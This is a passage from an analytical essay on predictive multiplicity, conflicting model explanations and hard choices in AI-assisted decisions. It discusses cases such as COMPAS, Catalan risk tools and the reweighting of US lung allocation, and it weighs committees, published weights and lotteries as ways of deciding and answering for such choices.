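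In one case from the COMPAS data, the best model predicted that a person would be arrested again, and a rival with the same error rate predicted that he would not. Their explanations also differed. In the best model, having at least two prior offences raised the score by as much as being 46 or older lowered it, while in the rival the offences counted twice as much as age. Both models are points scores that anyone can read, so the problem is not a lack of interpretability.

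Later studies have found anything from very little disagreement to a great deal. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on medical images, with 50 copies for each combination of dataset and model design. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, yet they disagreed about 1.2 per cent of the images in one set of blood cells and about 50 per cent in one set of breast ultrasounds. A patient's diagnosis could therefore depend on a random number. Every copy was wrong on some of the same images, so agreement does not show that a diagnosis is right.

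The most reassuring results come from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 alternative points-based models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. The models varied considerably in the points they gave for each fact, yet two picked at random gave a randomly chosen person the same classification 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 gave the same classification to nearly 70 per cent of people. Most differences involved people close to the cut-off.

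For the remaining 30 per cent, more than 550 of the 1,881 people in the test, at least one model still gave a different answer. Comparing only 78 models may also miss some disagreement. When Marx and colleagues replaced their exhaustive search of the COMPAS data with a quick comparison of 1,100 models, ambiguity appeared to be 10 per cent instead of 44. But those 1,100 models differed only in a technical setting. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set can closely match the results from about two million models if developers vary the training data as well as the settings. A bank could therefore estimate reasonably well, without great expense, how many of its applicants would get a different answer from another model.

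### Explanations that disagree

Even when every model refuses an applicant, the reasons she receives may depend on which one the bank uses. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP explanations from pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the two explanations ranked the inputs by importance very differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical order. In the paper's example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but one explanation gives prior convictions as the main factor and the other gives age.

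Both explanations may be faithful, because the models really do work differently. Better explanation tools would not remove this kind of disagreement.

Different tools can also give conflicting explanations of the same model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods and found that they often differed on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and whether an input counted for or against the result. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 often encountered such conflicts in their work. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 per cent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

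Some of these conflicts are only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods often calculate different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies two sources of disagreement: how methods treat inputs that affect each other, and how they treat inputs that tend to occur together. April's application illustrates the first. SHAP gave her postcode −0.20 and her experience +0.10 because it divides their joint effect equally. A method that removed one input at a time from the full application would report −0.25 and +0.05. Both calculations are correct, but Herbert would have to know what each one measures.

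Sometimes a tool gives different explanations for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same person, each time with a different sample of 100 other people's records. For one neural network trained on credit data, two runs gave different leading factors in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. A better sampling method reduced this to 32 per cent. On two smaller datasets, the leading factor stayed the same about 96 per cent of the time. This instability is a technical fault, and larger samples can reduce it but require more computing.

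All this weakens the case for explanations where Kozlovski thought it was strongest. An explanation can protect April from a bad reason only if it reliably includes that reason. If her postcode ranks first in one run and fourth in the next, Herbert may never become suspicious, and a company that wants to keep it that way can rerun the tool until the postcode ranks lower.

### People face the same limit

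A doctor who chose A without any software would have just as much trouble answering B. If the reasons favour neither patient, there is no reason why A's claim prevailed, so nobody can give one. More discussion would not necessarily produce one either. In *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues report on focus groups whose members understood the dilemma but could not agree on how to resolve it. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* accepts that a person may use AI to gather information and reflect on her values and still be unable to rank her options.

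This reply succeeds in defending the doctor's answerability, but not the attributability of the decision to her. She is no less answerable for lacking an answer that nobody could have, and it would be wrong to blame the software for that lack. But when she chooses alone and gives priority to urgency, the decision expresses something she cares about, and B can argue with her about it. A decision based on a weight she has never considered does not express anything she cares about in this way.

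Software also repeats the same judgement far more often than any doctor can. If doctors judge differently, a patient like B will lose in some hospitals and win in others, but if all the hospitals use software with a weight of 0.5, she will lose everywhere. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between models can be beneficial because it may keep the same people from being shut out by every institution.

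### "Both were eligible, and we chose A"

Perhaps the doctor can simply tell B that there was enough reason to treat either patient, but the hospital could treat only one and chose A. On Raz's view, this answer hides nothing and needs no further reason. Kozlovski wants more because he assumes that a justification must compare the options, but he too accepts that mentioning a banana's creaminess may be enough to show that it was an acceptable choice.

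The answer preserves accountability, because a doctor who chooses an eligible patient for a legitimate reason has done nothing blameworthy. It also preserves much of answerability, because B learns why it was permissible to treat A and that a weaker claim was not the reason she lost.

The hospital must be able to show that both patients were eligible. An explanation of the ranking at a weight of 0.5 shows only that A came first. The hospital can know that B was also eligible only if somebody has worked out which weights are defensible, and that takes moral argument. Saying that both candidates were eligible can also hide prejudice. Suppose April and Abigail were both eligible for the management post and Herbert's company chose Abigail. That might be acceptable. But if the company chose the white candidate whenever two candidates were eligible, each decision would look defensible by itself,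 and only a review of many decisions would reveal the discrimination.

The claim "we chose" must also be true. If nobody at the hospital ever considered the weight, the doctor can say that A was eligible but not that anyone chose A over B, and the attributability gap remains. The bank is in an even weaker position, because it aimed to lend to people who would repay, so rejecting such an applicant was not one of two equally acceptable results. It can say only that both models were eligible and that it chose one of them.

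### How rare are such cases?

Kozlovski calls reasons underdetermination widespread but concedes that researchers still have to show this with real examples. *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* makes a similar point against people who defend lotteries on the grounds that patients' claims are incommensurable. They would have to show that reliable comparisons are impossible, not just costly or difficult, and that this happens often enough to justify a general policy. The paper finds that they have not done so.

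Nobody has a figure for how common hard choices are, and the figures on predictive multiplicity cannot provide one. An ambiguity of 44 per cent means that the choice of model affects many predictions, not that the reasons are evenly matched in 44 per cent of decisions about defendants.

If evenly matched reasons are rare, this argument does not apply to any of the three kinds of responsibility in most decisions, because the reasons settle the matter and a faithful explanation can state them. But scarcity tends to produce the cases where it does apply. Suppose a hospital has 50 kidneys and a ranked list of 100 patients. Hardly anyone would dispute that the first patient should come before the hundredth, but the 50th and 51st have similar total scores, and a slightly different weight might reverse their order. The Catalan models also disagreed mainly about people near the cut-off. Evenly matched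 reasons could therefore be rare among all the comparisons a hospital might make and still be common among those that determine who goes without a kidney.

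## Ways to decide and to answer for the choice

If the reasons favour neither the 50th patient nor the 51st, a hospital with 50 kidneys must still give the last one to somebody. The patient who does not get it can ask who decided and on what grounds. The software could hand such cases to a person, a public body could set the weights in advance, or the hospital could draw lots. What the doctor can truthfully tell that patient depends on which method the hospital adopts.

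### Handing the case to a person

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI cannot resolve hard choices and that people should not ask it to. The argument relies on Chang's theory that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A system that learns from data needs an objective function, a formula that gives each result a single number, which training raises or lowers. Two numbers are either equal or one is greater, so no two numbers can correctly represent the claims of A and B if A and B are on a par.

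Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers its objective by observing doctors, would not help. When a doctor treats A, the system infers that she thinks A's claim is at least as strong as B's, but she may have chosen A while thinking the two were on a par. People also often form a preference only while choosing, so she may have had no earlier preference for the system to discover.

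Software designers face hard choices too. Suppose a company wants its hiring software to treat men and women fairly, and 50 of the 100 male applicants and 30 of the 100 female applicants are qualified. If the software selects everyone who is qualified, qualified men and women have the same chance, but 50% of all the men are selected and only 30% of the women. To select equal shares, it would have to reject some qualified men or accept some unqualified women. Goodman cites a survey with more than twenty definitions of fairness, and a proof that three attractive conditions cannot in general all be met together. Somebody must choose a definition before the software can apply it, and Goodman thinks that some of the rival definitions are on a par.

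That last step is too quick, because two definitions can conflict even when one is clearly better for a particular job. A hospital, for example, should surely not hire unqualified surgeons to equalise the shares. Software can also apply any weight or definition it is given, so the argument has to be about what a choice by software would lack. On Chang's account, when the reasons do not settle a decision, a person can commit to an option and so create a new reason for it. The person can also drift, which means choosing an option without committing to it. A doctor who accepts a weight of 0.5 because it was already on the screen is drifting, and Goodman considers drifting a serious moral failing when the stakes are high.

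Chang's *Human in the Loop!* draws a more hopeful conclusion and proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices. *The Parity Model*, by Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes how this might work in recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee, which discusses which values matter most. The committee's answer settles the case and changes the algorithm for later ones. The one-year project used simplified "toy" models, so it cannot show how well the design would work in a real personnel department.

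Such an alert would help Herbert. If he learned that April and Abigail were too close to rank, he could no longer treat the output as a verdict. He would have to form his own view, and could then defend it as his.

### Committing on someone else's behalf

Chang's team is also developing an app to help people with their own hard choices, which sets out the values at stake and asks what the user is willing to commit to. Someone who uses it to choose music over law bears most of the consequences herself, and if her commitment creates a new reason, it is a reason for her. But if the doctor commits to urgency and treats patient A, patient B can fairly ask why a commitment she didn't make should count against her.

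To answer, the doctor needs authority, which she cannot create by an act of will. She may have it if the hospital has made her responsible for setting priorities within certain limits and others can review what she does. Judges and examiners have this kind of discretion. With that authority, she could tell B what priority she set and why it was hers to set, and B could dispute whether she stayed within the limits.

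Timing is also a problem, because the committee in the recruitment example already knows who the candidates are when it commits. Members who like Abigail may end up committing to whatever she does best. They could reduce this risk by considering the trade-off without the candidates' files. A hospital committee, for instance, could decide whether four points of urgency should outweigh three points of benefit before it learned which patient was which.

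The committee's decision will also affect later candidates, who had no say in it. And if each doctor makes her own commitments, B's treatment will depend on which doctor is on duty.

To meet these objections, someone with authority would have to make the commitment without knowing whom it would favour, and then apply it to everyone. Such a commitment would be very nearly a published rule. Chang's proposal therefore suits people deciding about their own lives, and organisations prepared to turn their commitments into policy, much better than it suits a doctor deciding alone between two files.

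### Why an optimiser misses a hard choice

Chang's design also needs software that can distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot do this, and calls this failure the identification problem. Wang uses "incommensurable" more broadly than Chang does, for any two options that are not equal but neither of which is better. Agents miss such cases because their designers build them as optimisers, which look for the best option given their objectives. Optimising for several objectives, called multi-objective optimisation, has two basic forms.

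Scalarised optimisation combines the objectives into one score, as the hospital does when it gives urgency a weight of 0.5. The method assumes that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal, which decision theorists call completeness. Hard choices are cases where this assumption is false, so the score cannot identify them.

Pareto optimisation uses no weights and discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It would keep both A and B, because A is more urgent and B would benefit more. If the choice were instead between A and a third patient, C, who scores 1 for urgency and 5.1 for benefit, it would also keep both, because C is very slightly ahead on benefit, even though A ranks first whenever the weight on urgency is above about 0.01. It would also keep A and B if their scores were equal. Pareto optimisation therefore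 shows that a choice involves a trade-off, but not whether the trade-off is hard.

A model's nearly equal probabilities for two options are no better as a guide, because the model may lack information or the options may be equally good.

Language models complicate the argument because they can often give a sensible account of why a user's choice is hard. Wang replies that the model is only playing the part of a decision-maker and has no objectives of its own at stake. The hospital does not need to settle this, because its doctors only want a reliable warning when a choice is hard. But Wang also doubts that developers could train a model to give one. Records of past decisions do not show whether a doctor preferred A, picked A arbitrarily or deliberated until a preference formed. Asking doctors to label their hard choices would not help much, because few people can reliably tell whether two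 options are incommensurable, whether they are equal, or whether they themselves are just unsure which is better.

Wang does not consider this difference between AI agents and people a fault in itself. Ordinary software has never recognised hard choices either, and people have used it without complaint. The difference becomes a more serious problem when agents do more general work with less supervision. Even if experts were all certain that no single weight is correct, the agent would still have to act on one.

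### Comparing several sets of weights

As a possible remedy, Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring models, each with a different permissible set of weights, and letting it prefer one option to another only when every model ranks that option higher. Suppose the hospital uses three models that weight urgency at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The first ranks B ahead of A and the other two rank A ahead of B, so the system reports a hard choice. If B's expected benefit rises from 8 to 8.2, the rankings still differ, as the small-improvement test requires. All three models rank A ahead of C, so that choice is easy.

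With only two considerations, the hospital hardly needs AI for this. A's lead over B rises steadily as urgency gets more weight, so the hospital can tell whether their order changes by checking just the two ends of the range.

Choosing the range is harder. If the hospital allowed only weights from 0.45 to 0.55, every model would favour A and no doctor would receive a warning, so whoever sets the range decides which patients get a second look. The system would also give the same warning whether the correct weight is unknown or does not exist, although Wang intends the remedy for the second situation. Wang presents the system as a conceptual sketch and has not tested whether it is technically feasible.

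A person cannot always respond to the warning. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk on a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. Wang therefore rejects the idea that people should take over whenever a choice is hard. Hospitals also have to allocate kidneys quickly, but they can decide on a procedure long before a kidney arrives.

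Even a system that recognised hard choices would face what Wang calls the resolution problem. Resolving a hard choice here means going from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering what they care about. Some AI systems can modify their own objectives to a limited extent, but under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes.

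It may be better that they cannot do more, because an agent that could revise its own priorities might adopt harmful ones and would be harder to explain. Wang weighs these risks against possible gains and reaches no verdict. B, at least, would gain little, because nobody would have authorised the new priorities.

### Publishing the weights for American lungs

*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) treats hard choices as political. Chang's theory concerns one person or authority weighing the options, whereas an AI system affects many people with different interests and unequal power. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what such a system should aim for. They want developers to deliberate with the people affected and give them ongoing ways to influence the design.

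A public body could apply this idea by debating the weights openly and fixing them before any patient's file arrives. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ matching in the United States, has done something similar for lungs. Its older rules sorted candidates into 36 classes. Under them, a very ill candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of a healthier one 249 miles away whose blood type matched exactly (Miller and Alcorn, 2021, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*).

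Those rules contained no explicit weights, but researchers worked out which weights would come closest to reproducing them. For adult donors, distance accounted for 81 per cent of the score and medical priority for only 10 per cent. The network had never looked at its policy in this way, and the result was very different from what 196 people wanted when they were asked to compare the factors in pairs. They gave high priority to children, to survival before and after a transplant, and to candidates whose biology makes them hard to match. Most gave efficiency a low priority, except those who worked with the organisations that recover organs.

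The network's lung committee then tested weights in simulations. It tried four sets in a first round and then six more, in which survival before and after a transplant together made up between 40 and 50 per cent of the score. This was in line with the range of answers in the public exercise, so the committee was in effect exploring a range of defensible weights. It also used an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed the trade-offs of each change. For example, raising the weight for children above 30 per cent would have brought them no further gain.

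According to OPTN, the board approved the new score in December 2021, and it took effect on 9 March 2023. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

This process gives an unsuccessful candidate much of what B lacked. She can find out the weights, who set them and what alternatives they considered, and she can argue with those people about their choice. The process does not prove that the weights are right. The 196 participants were volunteers, many of whom had heard of the exercise through professional or patient groups, and a different mix of people might have given different answers.

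### How the lung weights changed

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that organs were going to candidates out of order more often, and that the rise coincided with the new lung score. According to an OPTN (2025) summary of the lung committee's October meeting, the committee wanted to adjust the priority for blood type and see how its earlier efficiency measures worked. The board asked it to consider changing the weights instead.

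At the committee's meeting on 17 November, described in another OPTN (2025) summary, twelve members recommended no change for now. They had seen out-of-order allocation fall recently, and worried that giving efficiency more weight would harm children, short candidates and people with blood type O. When the vice chair asked which change they would choose if they had to, nine picked a version that raised the weight on efficiency to 15 per cent, and three abstained.

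Three days later the board adopted that weight as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of its meeting. The public could comment only afterwards, within six months of the change taking effect. The measure would lapse after twelve months unless the board adopted or replaced it. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights, rounded here:

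| Part of the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes matching difficult | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 or a past living donor | 25% | 23.6% |
| Efficiency, based on distance | 10% | 15% |

The board reduced every other weight in proportion, so the balance between urgency and expected benefit stayed the same, but distance counted for more relative to everything else. Suppose a distant candidate has 40 points for the other factors and 4 of the 10 points for efficiency, while a nearer one has 36 and 7. The distant candidate leads by 44 to 43. Under the new weights, and ignoring a simultaneous change in how distance earns points, the nearer candidate leads by 44.5 to 43.8, even though neither patient's health has changed.

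Patients' groups objected strongly. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained in a letter that the decision had gone ahead without clear public communication or patient engagement. In a later update, the foundation reported that the change had taken effect in May 2026 and quoted an international society of heart and lung specialists, which thought the network had not shown that there was a problem or that the remedy would work.

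Publishing the weights made this dispute possible and made people's claims easier to check. One public comment on OPTN's page objected that all five points had come from the biological factors, but the table shows that those factors lost less than one point. Patients could not have had this argument about a weight hidden in a trained model. But publication did not guarantee deliberation, since the network had spent years consulting on the original weights and the board changed them within weeks, against its own committee's advice.

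Published weights also explain a decision only if people follow them. According to the OPTN summary of the November meeting, a government representative told the committee that about 15 per cent of lungs had gone to candidates out of order in 2024. A candidate passed over for one of those lungs could not have learned the real reason from an explanation of her score, even a perfect one.

Fixed weights also risk disadvantaging the same people every time, whereas a lottery would at least spread the losses among candidates. A representative of the national transplant registry pointed out at that meeting that short candidates, many of them women, already wait longer for suitable lungs, and that those who also have blood type O wait even longer.

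### Drawing lots

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness often requires randomization. It relies on Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good even if there is not enough for everyone. If a ranking always puts person A first, person B's claim has no effect, whereas a lottery respects her claim by giving her a chance, even if she loses.

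Jain and colleagues also consider what happens when many organisations make similar decisions. Suppose April applies to ten companies, each of which has one other eligible candidate. She gets no job if all ten use software that ranks her just below the other candidate, but if each company tosses a coin instead, her chance of losing all ten times is one in 1,024. Randomising can also help the companies, because an employer that always chooses the same kind of candidate never learns how other kinds would have done.

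In some cases a lottery does not reduce accuracy. The bank with two equally good models could toss a coin for each of the 80 applicants on whom the models disagree. It would make 40 mistakes among them on average, as many as either model would, and its overall accuracy would stay at about 90 per cent. No applicant would lose merely because of which model the bank happened to adopt.

A lottery also lets the doctor tell B, simply and truthfully, that both patients were eligible and that A won the draw. Nobody judged B's claim to be weaker, and prejudice could not have affected the draw itself. Similarly, a company that drew lots between eligible candidates could not quietly prefer the white one each time.

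But prejudice can still affect who is eligible, and most of the argument would shift to eligibility. If the hospital drew lots among all 100 patients on its list, the last would have the same chance as the first, which would be hard to defend. The hospital would need a rule for when two claims are close enough to draw lots, and it would have to give reasons for that rule. If there is a correct weight that nobody knows, a coin toss between A and B has an even chance of favouring the weaker claim.

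A lottery with equal chances is easier to justify than one that favours A. She ranks first on about 61 per cent of the range from 0.35 to 0.55 and B on 39 per cent, so the hospital could set their chances accordingly. But this would assume that every weight in the range deserves equal consideration and that the range ends exactly where the hospital says it does, which would bring back the false precision the lottery was supposed to avoid. Equal chances require only that the hospital found no sufficient reason to prefer either patient.

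Chang objects that flipping a coin is never "intrinsically permissible" in a hard choice. She means that the relation between the options never justifies it, although something else, such as saving time, might. Wang disagrees, and thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often unfitting when much more is at stake. Someone who tosses a coin over whether to become a musician does seem to be avoiding something. But the hospital has a reason to draw lots, which is to treat patients impartially. That reason does not depend on how their claims compare, so Chang's objection allows for it.

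Wang also worries that randomising partly releases the decision-maker from accountability, because the result no longer depends on their judgement. This is true of the result, but the hospital must still answer for the eligibility rule, for choosing to use a lottery and for running it honestly.

### A record of the decision

For allocating kidneys and lungs, publicly set weights seem a better starting point than a doctor's commitment, because strangers are competing for a public good and need the same rule everywhere. A lottery is a reasonable addition when different defensible weights would rank the patients differently. A private company choosing a manager has more freedom to commit to its own priorities, as long as it does so before it knows who will benefit.

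Whichever procedure the hospital adopts, it should write down how it reached its decision when it makes it. A record drawn up only after B complains could become a search for respectable reasons. If the hospital had adopted a weight of 0.5, the record might look like this:

| Entry | What the hospital records | Can explainable AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible options | A and B both met the published criteria, and there was one place. | Partly. It can show whom the software considered, but cannot justify the criteria. |
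| Reasons for each | A scored 9 for urgency and 5 for benefit. B scored 5 and 8. The medical data behind each score are on file. | Yes, if the explanation is faithful. It cannot show that these are good reasons. |
| Defensible weights | Urgency may count for 0.35 to 0.55. The order changes at about 0.43. | Only the point at which the order changes. |
| Weight or procedure used | Urgency counted for 0.5, so A led by 0.5. The doctor followed the ranking. | The weight and the lead, but not what the doctor did. |
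| Who chose it, and why | The allocation committee chose the weight after a public consultation, before either patient joined the list. Its reasons are in the minutes. | No. |
| How to challenge it | B can ask a reviewer with power to change the decision to correct her scores. She can object to the weight at the committee's next review. | Partly. It can show that B would have ranked first with an urgency score above 6 or a benefit score above 9. |

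If the hospital had drawn lots, the fourth entry would describe the draw and its result, and the fifth would record who had decided to use a draw. Most of the record would be the same for every patient, so a doctor would need to add only the scores and what she did. B should not see A's medical file, but a reviewer could check A's scores on B's behalf.

Many organisations would find the entry on who chose the weight the hardest to complete. If the software had learned its weight from past decisions, or a supplier had left it at the default, the hospital would have to write that nobody chose it. The hospital would do better to discover this while filling in the form than after B has asked.
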